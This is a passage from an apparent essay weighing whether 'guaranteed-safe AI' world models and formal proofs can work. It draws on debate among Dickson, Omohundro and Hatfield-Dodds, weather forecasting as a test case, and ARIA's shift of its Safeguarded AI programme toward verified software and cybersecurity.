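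Dickson also argues that to prove a strand of DNA cannot harm anyone, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation of a whole body would also have to start from a detailed description of that body. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that rate would produce about 1.4 million petabytes. He concludes that in the near term researchers can hope at best for guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

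A commenter thought that Dickson had made the task harder than it is. Dalrymple and colleagues' suggestions include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine can check an order against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating the human body. But the list would miss new pathogens, which are a large part of what worries people about powerful AI.

The definition of guaranteed-safe AI allows upper limits on the probability of harm, though Dickson also writes as if supporters mostly promise a failure rate of zero. A better question is whether anyone can justify a low enough limit. Weather is a useful test because it has much of what Dickson says is missing elsewhere. Even with known equations and plentiful observations, forecasters cannot justify a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the reservoir. This supports Dickson's conclusion whether the forecast comes from the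 IFS or from GenCast.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper and an earlier one that Dickson criticises, answered in the comments. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but disagreed about what follows from them. He argued that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they do not need to verify every possible system. For example, a programmer can easily write a program that provably finishes, even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish.

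Omohundro also argued that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits based on those laws. He expected AI systems to soon take over the laborious work of writing proofs.

Another participant replied that these levels are much more loosely linked than Omohundro suggested. In practice, engineers use approximations made for one purpose, fit them to measurements and add generous safety margins. Weather forecasting supports this reply, since ECMWF has to fit its convection scheme to measurements.

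The weather record is much weaker evidence against Omohundro's point about design. Nobody designed the atmosphere to be predictable, but engineers can give a dam an overflow channel so large that the dam's safety hardly depends on the forecast. Learned models may well predict natural systems better than any readable model, but engineers could still build machines whose behaviour is easy to describe. Self-driving cars are a difficult middle case because people designed the car but not the pedestrians around it.

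Later in the same exchange, Omohundro described a narrower aim: protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI systems, with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. He did not claim to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. His questioner pointed out that a hostile AI system could also act outside the protected infrastructure.

Hatfield-Dodds, who favours formal verification as one method among several, thinks a world model only replaces the problem of convincing people that an AI system is safe with the problem of convincing them that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time listing the specific threats and explaining why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

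Moving the problem can still be an improvement. It is easier to argue about whether a drone will ever meet a wind stronger than 15 metres per second than about what a billion weights will do. Hatfield-Dodds's preferred list of threats also depends on beliefs about the world. A world model adds a way to calculate the consequences of those beliefs, which helps only if the beliefs are roughly right.

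### ARIA's change of course

The programme that was supposed to test many of these ideas has since changed direction. It had planned to pay a single organisation to adapt advanced AI systems to modelling and proving. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published that November, reports that the agency cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed. General AI systems had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he had wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. He had also come to think that the agency would more likely than not choose no applicant.

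ARIA decided to spend more on the tools themselves and to widen their use beyond the control of physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control depend. He preferred this kind of application partly because information technology projects get results sooner, which matters more if AI is about to change society quickly. He also argued that people will need better tools to supervise AI systems that carry out long research projects on their own.

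Ammann's new programme thesis, published in May 2026 after she became the programme's director, confirms the change. It moves £18 million from adapting AI systems to building tools, and makes cybersecurity the first area of application. It also gives a political reason, which is that international agreement to use powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

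Neither document gives the accuracy of explicit world models as a reason for the change, so the change is poor evidence that such models had failed. The programme had not run long enough to find out. If anything, ARIA's bitter lesson was about the systems that would write the models, because general AI systems made a specialised machine-learning project look unnecessary. That left open whether the models themselves should be readable.

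The new priorities do make the objection from weather less relevant to the programme's near future. A firewall deals with other software, whose rules people wrote down, so its world model can be short and close to exact, and a proof about it doesn't have to account for rain or human behaviour. The thesis cites an American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by experts, including on a crewed helicopter.

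Ammann still lists weather and climate modelling as a later application, but with the different goal of making scientific models easier to audit and combine. She says this may mean checking them for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could show, for example, that the rain leaving the atmosphere in one part of a model equals the water reaching the ground in another, but not that the model predicts the right amount of rain.

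The loss of hope for an international agreement matters more for the argument about competitiveness. Dalrymple set the 5% target on the assumption that the main developers might accept restrictions together. Without an agreement, an AI system that gives up performance for a guarantee has to compete with systems that don't, unless customers or regulators demand the guarantee. A somewhat less accurate world model is then a bigger handicap than it was in the original plan.
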